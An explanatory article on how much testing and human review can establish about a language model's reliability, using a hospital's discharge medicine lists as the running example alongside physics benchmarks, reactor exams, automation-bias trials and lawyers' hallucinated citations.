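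When errors share a cause, a test is less informative than the same number of independent trials. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested AI agents on research calculations in theoretical physics. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved 26 of 50 problems without web access but 21 with it. Chandra and colleagues trace most of the difference to a set of linked problems, where the agent made one early sign error and carried it through the rest. A model's errors on medicine lists can also share a cause. If the hospital's 300 test lists use only 30 chart layouts, and the model reads each layout either always correctly or always wrongly, the test amounts to 30 trials. A test with no errors would then rule out an error rate of one in ten, but not one in 100.

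Using a second model as a safeguard has the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even versions with nothing else in common tend to fail on the same ones. Two language models trained on much the same text also have that training in common. The hospital therefore has to test the pair together and count how often both get the same list wrong, instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

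A scorer who notices only a share d of the errors needs about 3/(p × d) clean trials, so a pharmacist who misses half the errors needs 600 lists instead of 300. Mistakes in the answer key can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but on closer examination the experts found the errors in their own solutions. This problem seems to be widespread in the field. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations, and that models had nearly saturated the leading benchmarks.

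Automatic scoring makes a large test practical, but the scoring needs testing too. Lybeck and colleagues used a common measure of text similarity, which rated the answers "211" and "208" gigapascals as 95% alike because only the number differed. A medicine list with the wrong dose would score equally well.

Finally, the tested system includes not only the model but also the prompt, the documents it can search, the settings and any tools. A supplier may change some of these without the hospital knowing. Strictly, the count goes back to zero after any change, even one that fixes an error. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm that fault could do.

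An average can improve while part of the work gets worse. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) Google's open model Gemma 4 on questions about reactors. Its overall accuracy rose from 52% to 76%. Accuracy on questions without pictures rose from 47% to 78%, but accuracy on questions with pictures fell from 71% to 65%. Only 136 questions had pictures, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but all five fine-tuned set-ups scored lower on them than the original model.

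### Why testing alone can't show extreme reliability

Some safety targets are far beyond the last row of the table. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this target isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Nuclear targets have become stricter. In 2011 they reported that the protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, was required to fail on no more than one demand in a billion. Twenty years earlier, the figure for the Sizewell B plant had been one in ten million.

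Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test for such targets. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They also considered whether finding and fixing faults would shorten the testing. They extended the trend in one experimental program's failure rate and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up first, so later faults tend to take longer to find, and fixing them tends to improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing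 time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take about 16 months. Many language model tasks fit this description. A hospital, for example, could run a year's stored medicine lists through a model within hours. But Butler and Finelli add that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking 30,000 medicine lists takes a pharmacist three years.

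Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe after a period without failures. If the assessor knows nothing else about the system, the chance that it will run for a further time t after running for a time t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. An assessor who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must have believed the system was that reliable before the test.

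Under these arguments, the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, in reply to writers who had credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They said they had never proposed such a figure. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But once a test is long enough, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the answer key are right.

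### What earlier evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Suppose a shutdown program is only a few lines long, engineers who have analysed it are 90% sure it contains no faults, and a fault would make it fail on one demand in 1,000. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the program is faulty drops from 10% to about 0.5%, and the chance that it fails on the next demand is about one in 180,000. Without the prior evidence, the same tests would rule out only failure rates above one in 1,000.

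Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article recommends giving more weight to this "probability of perfection". Good development practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has any particular failure rate. But most of the gain in the example comes from the 90%, which somebody has to justify. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) discusses how to assess claims that software is fault-free. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) observes that expensive analyses claiming accidents to be extremely improbable are often wrong. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* also accepts that testing before use can establish an upper limit on a system's rate of unsafe failures, but in practice not one low enough for systems such as avionics.

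The argument from perfection doesn't work for language models. Nobody can reasonably start out 90% sure that a general model never makes a mistake when it copies a medicine list, and engineers can't inspect its billions of parameters as they would a few lines of code. Nuclear regulators have said that the failure probability of AI cannot yet be quantified.

A developer's good record is not strong enough evidence to replace testing a new version of a model. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n attempts, someone with no other information should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. If ten successive versions of a model had met the hospital's target, the chance that the next one would meet it would be 11 in 12. That may justify a trial of the new version, but a one-in-12 chance of missing the target is too high to skip the test. The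 formula also assumes that the versions are alike, but developers release new versions because they differ from the old ones.

Testing is still worth doing when it can't show that a model meets the target. A clean test of 300 lists, for example, rules out a bad model. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

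### GPT-6 Astra and 50 physics problems

Chandra and colleagues used 50 unpublished problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and 46 without it. The researchers conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations.

Fifty problems are limited evidence of reliability, though. An agent with a true error rate of 9% would still get at least 49 right about one time in 20, so the result is compatible with an error rate of up to roughly 10%. The one problem the agent missed was unusual because it required working backwards from a curve to an equation, and no other agent solved it either. But even if that problem is excluded, 49 right out of 49 would rule out only error rates above 6%. The score without web access is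 compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%.

The range applies only to problems like these. The organisers mostly approached experts they knew, and every problem needed an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. Each agent attempted each problem once, and only the final answers counted.

A larger set would narrow the range, but an expert would need about a day per problem to prepare the answer key. Ruling out an error rate of one in 100 would take 300 correct answers in a row. Running the agent on those problems would cost less than $900, but preparing the answer key would take more than a year of full-time work. For an error rate of one in 10,000, it would take more than a century. A physicist who can check each result may not need that much testing, because 90% reliability would already save her a lot of work. An engineer who wants to use a calculation without checking it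 would need much more evidence.

### A small model and the reactor operators' exam

Hwang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on 14 past papers of an exam that the NRC used for trainee reactor operators. The exam covers generic fundamentals, such as reactor theory, components and thermodynamics. Each paper has about 50 multiple-choice questions, and the pass mark is 80%. The original model scored 52% and passed none. The best version, which could also search government handbooks, scored 79.8% and passed eight.

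A reader learns little from the eight passes beyond that average. A model that gets 80% of questions right will pass a paper with an 80% pass mark about half the time. Hwang and colleagues say nobody would call a human candidate who passed eight sittings out of 14 reliably qualified.

The papers exclude plant-specific regulations, technical specifications and emergency procedures. Human candidates must also pass a written exam about their own plant and an operating test. The result therefore covers general engineering knowledge and provides no evidence about what the model would advise during an emergency.

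The result also provides no evidence about leading models, because Hwang and colleagues didn't test any. They chose a model with 31 billion parameters that runs on one workstation, since nuclear companies often can't send plant documents to an outside supplier. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can't pass the exam.

The best fine-tuned version's average of 79% on exams for boiling water reactors hid a score of 68% on the March 2015 exam. The original model did about as well on that exam as on similar ones, which suggests that the questions weren't simply harder. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the training material neglected some of the exam's topics. A plant could look for such gaps by comparing a model's results on each topic before and after fine-tuning.

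### A 360-million-parameter model moves control rods

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller language model, with 360 million parameters, to choose how to move a reactor's control rods. The model received the current and desired power and wrote six numbers describing the movements, which a reactor simulator then carried out. When the researchers increased its training examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the share of runs that ended within 1% of the desired power rose from 6% to 92%.

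Each version of the model made 2,000 test runs, which is enough to take these figures seriously. The best version still missed the 1% band in about 160 runs and the 5% band in about 50. It never missed by more than 10%, which rules out a rate of such misses above about one in 670. A miss is not necessarily dangerous, since a reactor can be a few per cent off its intended power without harm.

All the runs began with the rods in the same positions and the plant in a normal state. Each involved a single decision, and none included faulty sensors or abnormal operation. They sampled only the part of the operational profile where accidents are least likely to begin. More runs like these would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show how reliable the model is in other conditions. Lee and colleagues therefore present the model as a possible component of a plant with other layers of protection,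 not as a safety system on its own.

This result comes closest of the three to a reliability test, because the simulator scores what happens after each action. It could also run millions of trials without a pharmacist or a physicist. The quality of the evidence would then depend on whether the simulator behaves like the plant, especially in abnormal situations, where data is scarcest.

### Why exams and benchmarks measure something else

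A model's score on an exam or benchmark can't show whether it will do better or worse in a particular job, because neither test is designed to reproduce how often each situation arises at work. An exam samples a syllabus, and a benchmark is usually a set of questions chosen to show differences between models. A model that gets 95% on a hard benchmark may get 99.9% on a routine job, or it may do worse than 95% because the job includes smudged charts and half-finished questions.

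An exam with an 80% pass mark allows ten wrong answers in 50, but nobody would accept an operator who got one action in five wrong. The regulator can accept that mark because the exam is only one of several requirements, and because people who understand the fundamentals usually have related abilities that the exam doesn't test. A language model with the same score may lack those abilities.

Many tests also grade only the final answer. Hwang and colleagues note that their model got full credit for a correct choice backed by faulty reasoning. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical physics, starts from the premise that a matching number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. Faulty reasoning matters at work because people reuse it. An engineer who accepts a model's faulty explanation of why a pump failed may apply it to the next pump and make the wrong repair.

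Public tests also become less useful with age. *PHYRD* points out that models may have been trained on the questions, and that a fixed set stops distinguishing between models once most of them do well. An organisation can still use benchmark scores to decide which models to test properly. If a model does badly on reactor fundamentals, a plant has good reason not to consider it for advising operators.

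### Build a test set for one job

The hospital should begin by defining a trial and a failure, because if it waits until it has seen the results, it will be tempted to excuse failures. A trial could be one complete discharge, from the real chart to the finished list. A failure could be any wrong or missing medicine, dose or instruction that might seriously harm the patient. The hospital would count clumsy wording and refusals separately. Refusing a difficult chart is safer than guessing, but a model that refuses too often is useless.

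The cases should come from a random sample of recent discharges and keep the original abbreviations, poor scans and staff requests, including the different ways staff phrase them. The hospital can rerun some cases with different wordings to measure how stable the answers are, but ten versions of one patient's chart still count as one patient.

A purely random sample contains few of the patients for whom mistakes are most dangerous. Suppose 5% of discharges are children and 1% are transplant patients. The table compares a random sample of 900 lists with a test of 300 lists from each group, assuming no failures in either.

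| Group | Lists in a random 900 | Error rate ruled out | Error rate ruled out with 300 from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other adults | 846 | above 0.4% | above 1% |
| Children | 45 | above 6% | above 1% |
| Transplant patients | 9 | above 28% | above 1% |

For the same amount of work, the second test provides much better evidence about the vulnerable groups and slightly worse evidence about everyone else. To estimate the overall error rate from it, the hospital has to weight each group's result by its share of discharges.

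Two pharmacists, working independently, should prepare each answer from the chart before they see the model's version. If they disagree, a third can decide. The pharmacists should also re-examine some of the lists that the model apparently got right. If they review the answer key only where the model disagrees with it, every correction favours the model, and they miss the errors that the key and the model share.

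The hospital needs one set of cases for improving the prompt and another, which the developers never see, for the final test. It should also check for near-copies across the two sets. Hwang and colleagues removed 711 practice questions whose text matched an exam question. They then searched the unmatched exam questions for short strings of letters that also appeared in the training material, and found 93 questions that were suspiciously similar, although excluding these barely changed the score. In a hospital, near-copies are most likely to come from patients who were discharged twice with almost the same medicines.

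Before the final test, the hospital should fix the model version, prompt and settings, and write down how many failures it will accept. If the model fails the test and the developers change the prompt, they need new cases for the next test, because they have already used the old ones to improve the prompt.

Suppose the model makes no serious errors in 300 lists from each group. The hospital can then rule out an error rate above about one in 100. If pharmacists catch 90% of the errors, up to one list in 1,000 could still reach a patient with a serious mistake, which is 20 a year. The target was one every five years. The model may well be good enough to meet that target, but showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 lists from each group with no serious errors. The hospital discharges only 200 transplant patients a year, so collecting that many lists from them would take 150 years.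 For those patients, at least, most of the safety has to come from review and from limits on the harm a wrong list can cause.

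## Design human review that catches errors

The hospital assumed in its calculations that its pharmacists would catch 90% of the model's serious errors. Trained professionals have missed far more than 10% of errors, even with the same advantages as these pharmacists, who know medicines, are responsible for what they sign, and can learn from the hospital how language models go wrong. How many errors reviewers catch depends a good deal on what they see, the order they see it in, and how often errors occur.

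### Trained physicians and wrong advice

In mid-2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, published in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians got sound recommendations for every case, while the other half got deliberate errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

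Physicians who got only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. But both groups got sound advice in three of the cases. If they did equally well on those three, the second group got the diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases where its advice was flawed.

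Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source does this. The trial can't rule that out, because it compared ChatGPT's wrong advice only with ChatGPT's right advice. A confident misdiagnosis in a senior colleague's referral letter might have lowered scores just as much. Nobody in the trial worked without advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 73%, the advice that included errors did them no net harm.

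To separate automation bias from the effect of wrong information from any trusted source, researchers could give physicians the same advice labeled as coming from ChatGPT, a senior colleague or a textbook, and give another group no advice. Suppose that, on cases where the advice was wrong, physicians without it scored 75%, those who were told it came from a colleague scored 55%, and those who were told it came from ChatGPT scored 50%. Wrong information from a trusted source would then account for 20 of the 25 points lost, and automation bias for the other five. Everyone given advice would have to read it, because otherwise a gap could arise just from physicians opening ChatGPT's advice more often than a colleague's.

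*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline. Wrong advice can therefore be worse than no advice, and experience protects people only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. As these reviews describe them, neither experiment compared the AI with a human adviser, so the objection by Zwaan and colleagues remains unanswered.

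The dispute matters to the hospital because the two explanations imply different remedies. If physicians defer specifically to machines, reminders that the machine is fallible should help. If any plausible draft misleads a reviewer who reads it before the chart, reminders about AI don't address the cause. The reviewer then needs to read the chart first, even when a junior doctor wrote the draft.

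### Warnings beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested reminders in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. This time, all 72 AI-trained physicians received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reminders probably helped, but the benefit could be anything from slight to large. The trial had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show whether the reminders undid half of the earlier 14-point loss. Physicians saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light or neither, so their effects can't be separated.

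The colours also came from language models. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was between that and 100%, and green at 100%. A light like this can be green beside a wrong recommendation or red beside a right one. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't show what physicians do when the light is wrong.

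Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors without a light, 80% of those marked red, and 40% of those marked green, because green reassures them. If the light marks 90% of the errors red and the rest green, reviewers catch 76% overall. If it marks half of them red, they catch 60%, the same as without the light. If it marks only 30% red, they catch 52%, which is worse than with no light. A false red does less harm, since it mostly wastes time, but reviewers who see many of them will learn to ignore the colour.

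An experiment on tools for checking AI answers gives some idea of what false reassurance does. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 members of the public check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Some participants could open the full article, some saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and the rest saw an explanation from what the instructions called a different AI. The researchers had told this second AI to justify each answer, right or wrong. When an answer was wrong, it sometimes pointed out the mistake anyway, but otherwise it gave participants false reassurance.

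The table shows the results. The detection and acceptance rates follow from the overall accuracy and acceptance figures in the study.

| What the checker saw | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 91% | 46 seconds |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 81% | 84% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 41% | 98% | 25 seconds |

Participants with explanations caught only about four in ten wrong answers and were just as confident as everyone else. Because they accepted nearly all the right answers, their overall accuracy was 81%, not reliably different from the 86% of those with the full article. An organisation that tracked only its reviewers' accuracy could easily miss the problem. This gets harder to detect as the model improves, because wrong answers make up less of the total and missing them lowers overall accuracy less.

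The paragraphs worked well for simple facts, such as where a study took place. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were more accurate than those with explanations. They also seemed to do better than those with paragraphs, though that difference could be chance. A discharge list also draws on several parts of a chart, so the hospital shouldn't show its pharmacists only the lines the software selects as relevant. Pharmacists would also know far more about the subject than these participants did, and might be harder to persuade.

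### Which changes to the screen help

A change that makes people reject more wrong advice is clearly an improvement only if they still use right advice. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

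Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The improvement was modest, and even with sources and no explanation, people correctly answered only 32% of the questions that Theta got wrong. This was partly because the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, and partly because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may also click more, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links in the study led to real and mostly accurate pages, which a model's citations don't always do.

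People agreed with 83% of the wrong answers that came with a consistent explanation, but with only 70% of those whose explanation contradicted itself. Review therefore gets harder as models improve, because their explanations contain fewer contradictions. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three other changes in a study of 400 participants. The first was a fixed disclaimer reminding people to verify the advice. The second highlighted words that the model, GPT-4o, had generated with low confidence. The third gave an argument for an answer without stating the answer, so that people had to work it out. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and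 then with advice that was often wrong.

The next table compares each change with a version from the same study that lacked it. In Kim and colleagues' study, that version was an answer with neither sources nor an explanation. Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the advice conflicted with a person's first answer, so the levels aren't comparable between studies.

| Change | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice followed | Study |
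|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | 22% → 32% | 67% → 73% | Kim and colleagues |
| Explanation | 22% → 17% | 67% → 78% | Kim and colleagues |
| Disclaimer (logic) | 44% → 56% | 66% → 71% | Bo and colleagues |
| Uncertain words highlighted (logic) | 44% → 62% | 66% → 52% | Bo and colleagues |
| Answer left unstated (logic) | 44% → 63% | 66% → 58% | Bo and colleagues |
| Answer left unstated (beans) | 15% → 43% | 91% → 67% | Bo and colleagues |

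Only sources and the disclaimer improved both columns. The disclaimer did so only on the logic questions, where its effect on the use of right advice could be due to chance. The typical session also lasted less than ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed warning over time. A pharmacist who sees the same sentence 50 times a day surely will.

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated both made people reject more right and wrong advice. The drop in the use of right advice could have been due to chance on the logic questions, but it was large and clear on the bean estimates when the answer was left unstated. Highlighting also reduced the share of people who adopted a helpful estimate almost in full, from 47% to 30%. Similarly, in the study by Irons and colleagues, the checkers who saw three paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected the most right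 answers.

Such a trade can still be worth making when errors do serious harm. Taken at face value, the highlighting figures for the logic questions mean that people rejected wrong advice 18 percentage points more often and followed right advice 14 points less often. If the model is right 99% of the time, the change is worthwhile when a wrong output does more than about 77 times as much harm as a right one does good. That would justify it for the client letter, where the ratio is 99, but not for a birthday card. This calculation assumes that a reviewer who rejects the advice has a safe alternative. A pharmacist may be able to ring the ward, but someone treating a patient in cardiac arrest may have no such option.

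Highlighting did much better in Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. Participants used an LLM search tool to choose between cars, and in one comparison the tool tended to get a car's cargo space wrong. Without highlighting, 26% chose the right car. When the tool marked doubtful figures in red, 53% did, and when it also marked reliable figures in green, 58% did.

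Part of the difference is that the red marks tended to fall on figures that were wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues had given the tool correct figures for almost everything except the first search on the difficult comparison, so most of its errors were in low-confidence figures. Their result therefore shows more about good warnings than about ordinary ones. The red marks also pointed to numbers that people could look up again, and many did. A highlighted word in a logical argument gives a reader nothing to look up, and Bo and colleagues didn't let participants consult other sources. Even with good warnings and a way to check them, more than 40% of the people in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment chose the wrong car. That experiment used GPT-3, but the advantage of a checkable warning probably doesn't depend on the model.

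Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered before seeing the advice, so it can't show how much answering first helps. The researchers included this step because crowdworkers who see the advice straight away have little reason to think for themselves, and they regard the step itself as a way to reduce over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since people without any other help still switched to wrong advice on the logic questions more than half the time. But only 36% of their first answers were right, and a pharmacist who works out a dose from the chart has much better grounds for keeping hers.

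Answering first takes about as long as doing the job without the model, so the hospital could reserve it for the items that can do the most harm, such as doses of insulin and blood thinners. The pharmacist would type those doses from the chart, and the software would then show her any that differ from the model's list. For the other medicines, she could see each line of the list beside the full chart, with a link to the entry it came from but without the model's justification for it.

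### Lawyers who didn't check

Participants in experiments may be careless because little depends on their answers. But many lawyers also file briefs with cases that an AI invented, even though they have a professional duty to verify the cases they cite and judges punish them for failing to do so.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Charlotin, lists court decisions about AI-invented material, typically fake citations. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal-technology company. The total roughly tripled in less than ten months, while judges were already imposing well-publicised penalties.

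The database shows that a great many AI outputs go unchecked even when people have a duty to check them and face penalties if they don't. It can't show how often lawyers fail to check, because it covers any party to a case and nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI and verified properly. Some of its growth must come from wider use of AI, and some from judges and opponents who now look for fakes.

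Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York. In June 2025, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. When the judge ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and so did a further brief he submitted while the matter was pending. He said he had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself.

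On 5 February 2026, the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client. In October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the problem. Looking up 60 cases at two minutes each would have taken two hours. The case is extreme but not unique. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a June 2026 ruling in a case where even the brief opposing sanctions for AI-invented citations contained more of them. High stakes don't guarantee that someone will check, either. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* concerns police testimony that ChatGPT had made up.

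Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, found that a sample of 114 such cases overwhelmingly involved lawyers working alone or in small firms. These lawyers may have no colleague or librarian to check a brief. But many lawyers work in such firms anyway, which weakens the finding as evidence for the value of a second reader.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. A lawyer can sign that statement without checking. A rule requiring the filer to attach the relevant page of each case, with the supporting passage marked, would be harder to satisfy without opening the case. The filer should also look up each case in a database of real judgments rather than rely on an AI legal research tool. The same article cites research in which such tools gave false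 or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, although they retrieved real documents.

Reviewers also do better when they know which kinds of error to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged a model's answers to scholarly questions. They rarely noticed invented citation details on their own, and one noticed only because the model got the expert's own name wrong. When they had a list of error types to check, some kinds of invented content were among the errors they found most often. A pharmacist's list could include wrong units, a stopped medicine that reappears, and a medicine on the chart that is missing from the discharge list. The last is the easiest to overlook because she can't find it by reading the discharge list alone.

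### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search X-ray images of bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The tools were no harder to see, but people spend less time searching when they rarely find anything. After dozens of pictures without a tool, they gave up sooner, often before they would have found one.

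Reading a medicine list differs from searching a picture, so the hospital shouldn't assume the 30% figure applies, but the same mechanism probably does. A pharmacist who has found no errors in 500 lists has correctly learned that the next one is almost certainly fine. Unlike a reviewer who skips checks as a model improves, she still opens and reads every list, but she stops looking before she reaches the error.

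It also makes most of the detection rates above optimistic. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases, Kim and colleagues in half of the answers, and Irons and colleagues in about 30%. Physicians who missed so many errors under those conditions might miss more on a ward where one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong. But they might also catch more there, because they would have real patients and could order another test. The hospital can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger, so it has to measure its own reviewers at work.

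Rewards don't easily fix the problem, because of the contracting paradox that Bastani and Cachon described in 2025. In the earlier example, the bonus for each caught error had to exceed about £22,000 once only one output in 1,000 was wrong. Few employers would offer that much, and few reviewers would stay alert for a bonus they earn about once in 1,100 checks. Paying a flat fee for each check doesn't help either, since the employer can't see whether the reviewer looked carefully.

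### Plant errors to measure the detection rate

The hospital can partly address both problems by planting errors in the work. Airport security systems similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch gives their detection rate.

Suppose the hospital processes about 1,700 discharge lists in a month and plants one serious error in each of 100 of them. The table shows what its pharmacists catch.

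| Type of planted error | Planted | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Wrong unit | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Missing medicine | 30 | 17 | 57% |
| All | 100 | 82 | 82% |

With 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 88%, all below the 90% the hospital had assumed. To keep seriously wrong lists to one in 100,000, the hospital would need a model that makes no more than one serious error in about 18,000 lists, instead of one in 10,000.

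The average also depends on the mix of planted errors. If 60% of the model's real errors are missing medicines, with the rest split evenly between wrong doses and wrong units, the pharmacists catch only about 71% of them. Planting obvious errors, such as absurd doses, mainly raises the measured catch rate. The hospital should therefore model the planted errors on those the model made in testing, matching their mix, wording and layout.

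The hospital can use the same month's figures to estimate how many errors got through. If the pharmacists also caught nine real errors, and they catch real errors as often as planted ones, the model made about 11 and about two reached patients. Otherwise, the hospital would have learned of those two only if a patient was harmed and someone traced the harm to the list. An estimate based on nine errors is rough, but it becomes more useful with more months of data.

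The software must hold back any list with a planted error until someone has removed the error, whether or not the pharmacist caught it. The safest method is to plant errors only in copies of old charts and mix the copies into the queue. Pharmacists should know that planted errors exist, but not when to expect them. The hospital must also count false alarms, because a pharmacist who rejected every list would catch every planted error.

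Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If 6% of lists contain a planted error, pharmacists find errors often enough to keep looking, so they probably catch more of the real ones too. The measured rate then holds only while the planting continues. A hospital that plants errors for a month, records a catch rate of 82% and then stops will probably catch a smaller share soon afterwards.

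Planted errors make bonuses more practical as well. If an employer plants errors in one output in 50 and pays for every error caught, real or planted, the £22,000 bonus falls to about £1,060. The employer still pays an average of £20 per check, but the reviewer earns the bonus about once in 53 checks. A deduction for false alarms would discourage her from flagging everything.

### A second reviewer

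If one pharmacist catches 80% of the errors and another also catches 80%, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss only 4%, since 20% of 20% is 4%. That is true only if the errors that one misses are no harder than average for the other. Some errors are hard for everybody. If m is the average chance that a reviewer misses an error, and the two work separately and are equally skilled, the share that both miss is

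m² + the variance of m from one error to another.

The variance is zero only when all errors are equally hard to spot. The table gives the result for different patterns, all with reviewers who each catch 80% of errors when working alone.

| Pattern of misses | Both miss |
|---|---|
| All errors equally hard, reviewers independent | 4% |
| Half the errors easy (95% caught), half hard (65% caught) | about 6% |
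| The second reviewer relaxes and catches half of what the first missed | 10% |
| Both miss exactly the same errors | 20% |

The formula doesn't cover the third row, because those reviewers don't work separately. A pharmacist who sees a colleague's signature on a list has a reason to read it faster, and the colleague may have read it faster because she knew somebody else would check it. To avoid this, the hospital can hide each reviewer's decision from the other until both have finished. It can also give them different jobs, so that one could compare the list with the chart while the other asks the patient what they take at home. The patient may well mention a medicine that the chart and the list both leave out.

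Planted errors can show how much a second reviewer adds. Suppose two pharmacists separately check lists with the same 100 planted errors, and each misses 20. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about four of the same errors. If they both miss 11, the second check cuts missed errors from 20 to 11 and doubles the cost. The hospital might spend its money better by having one pharmacist calculate the riskiest doses from the chart.

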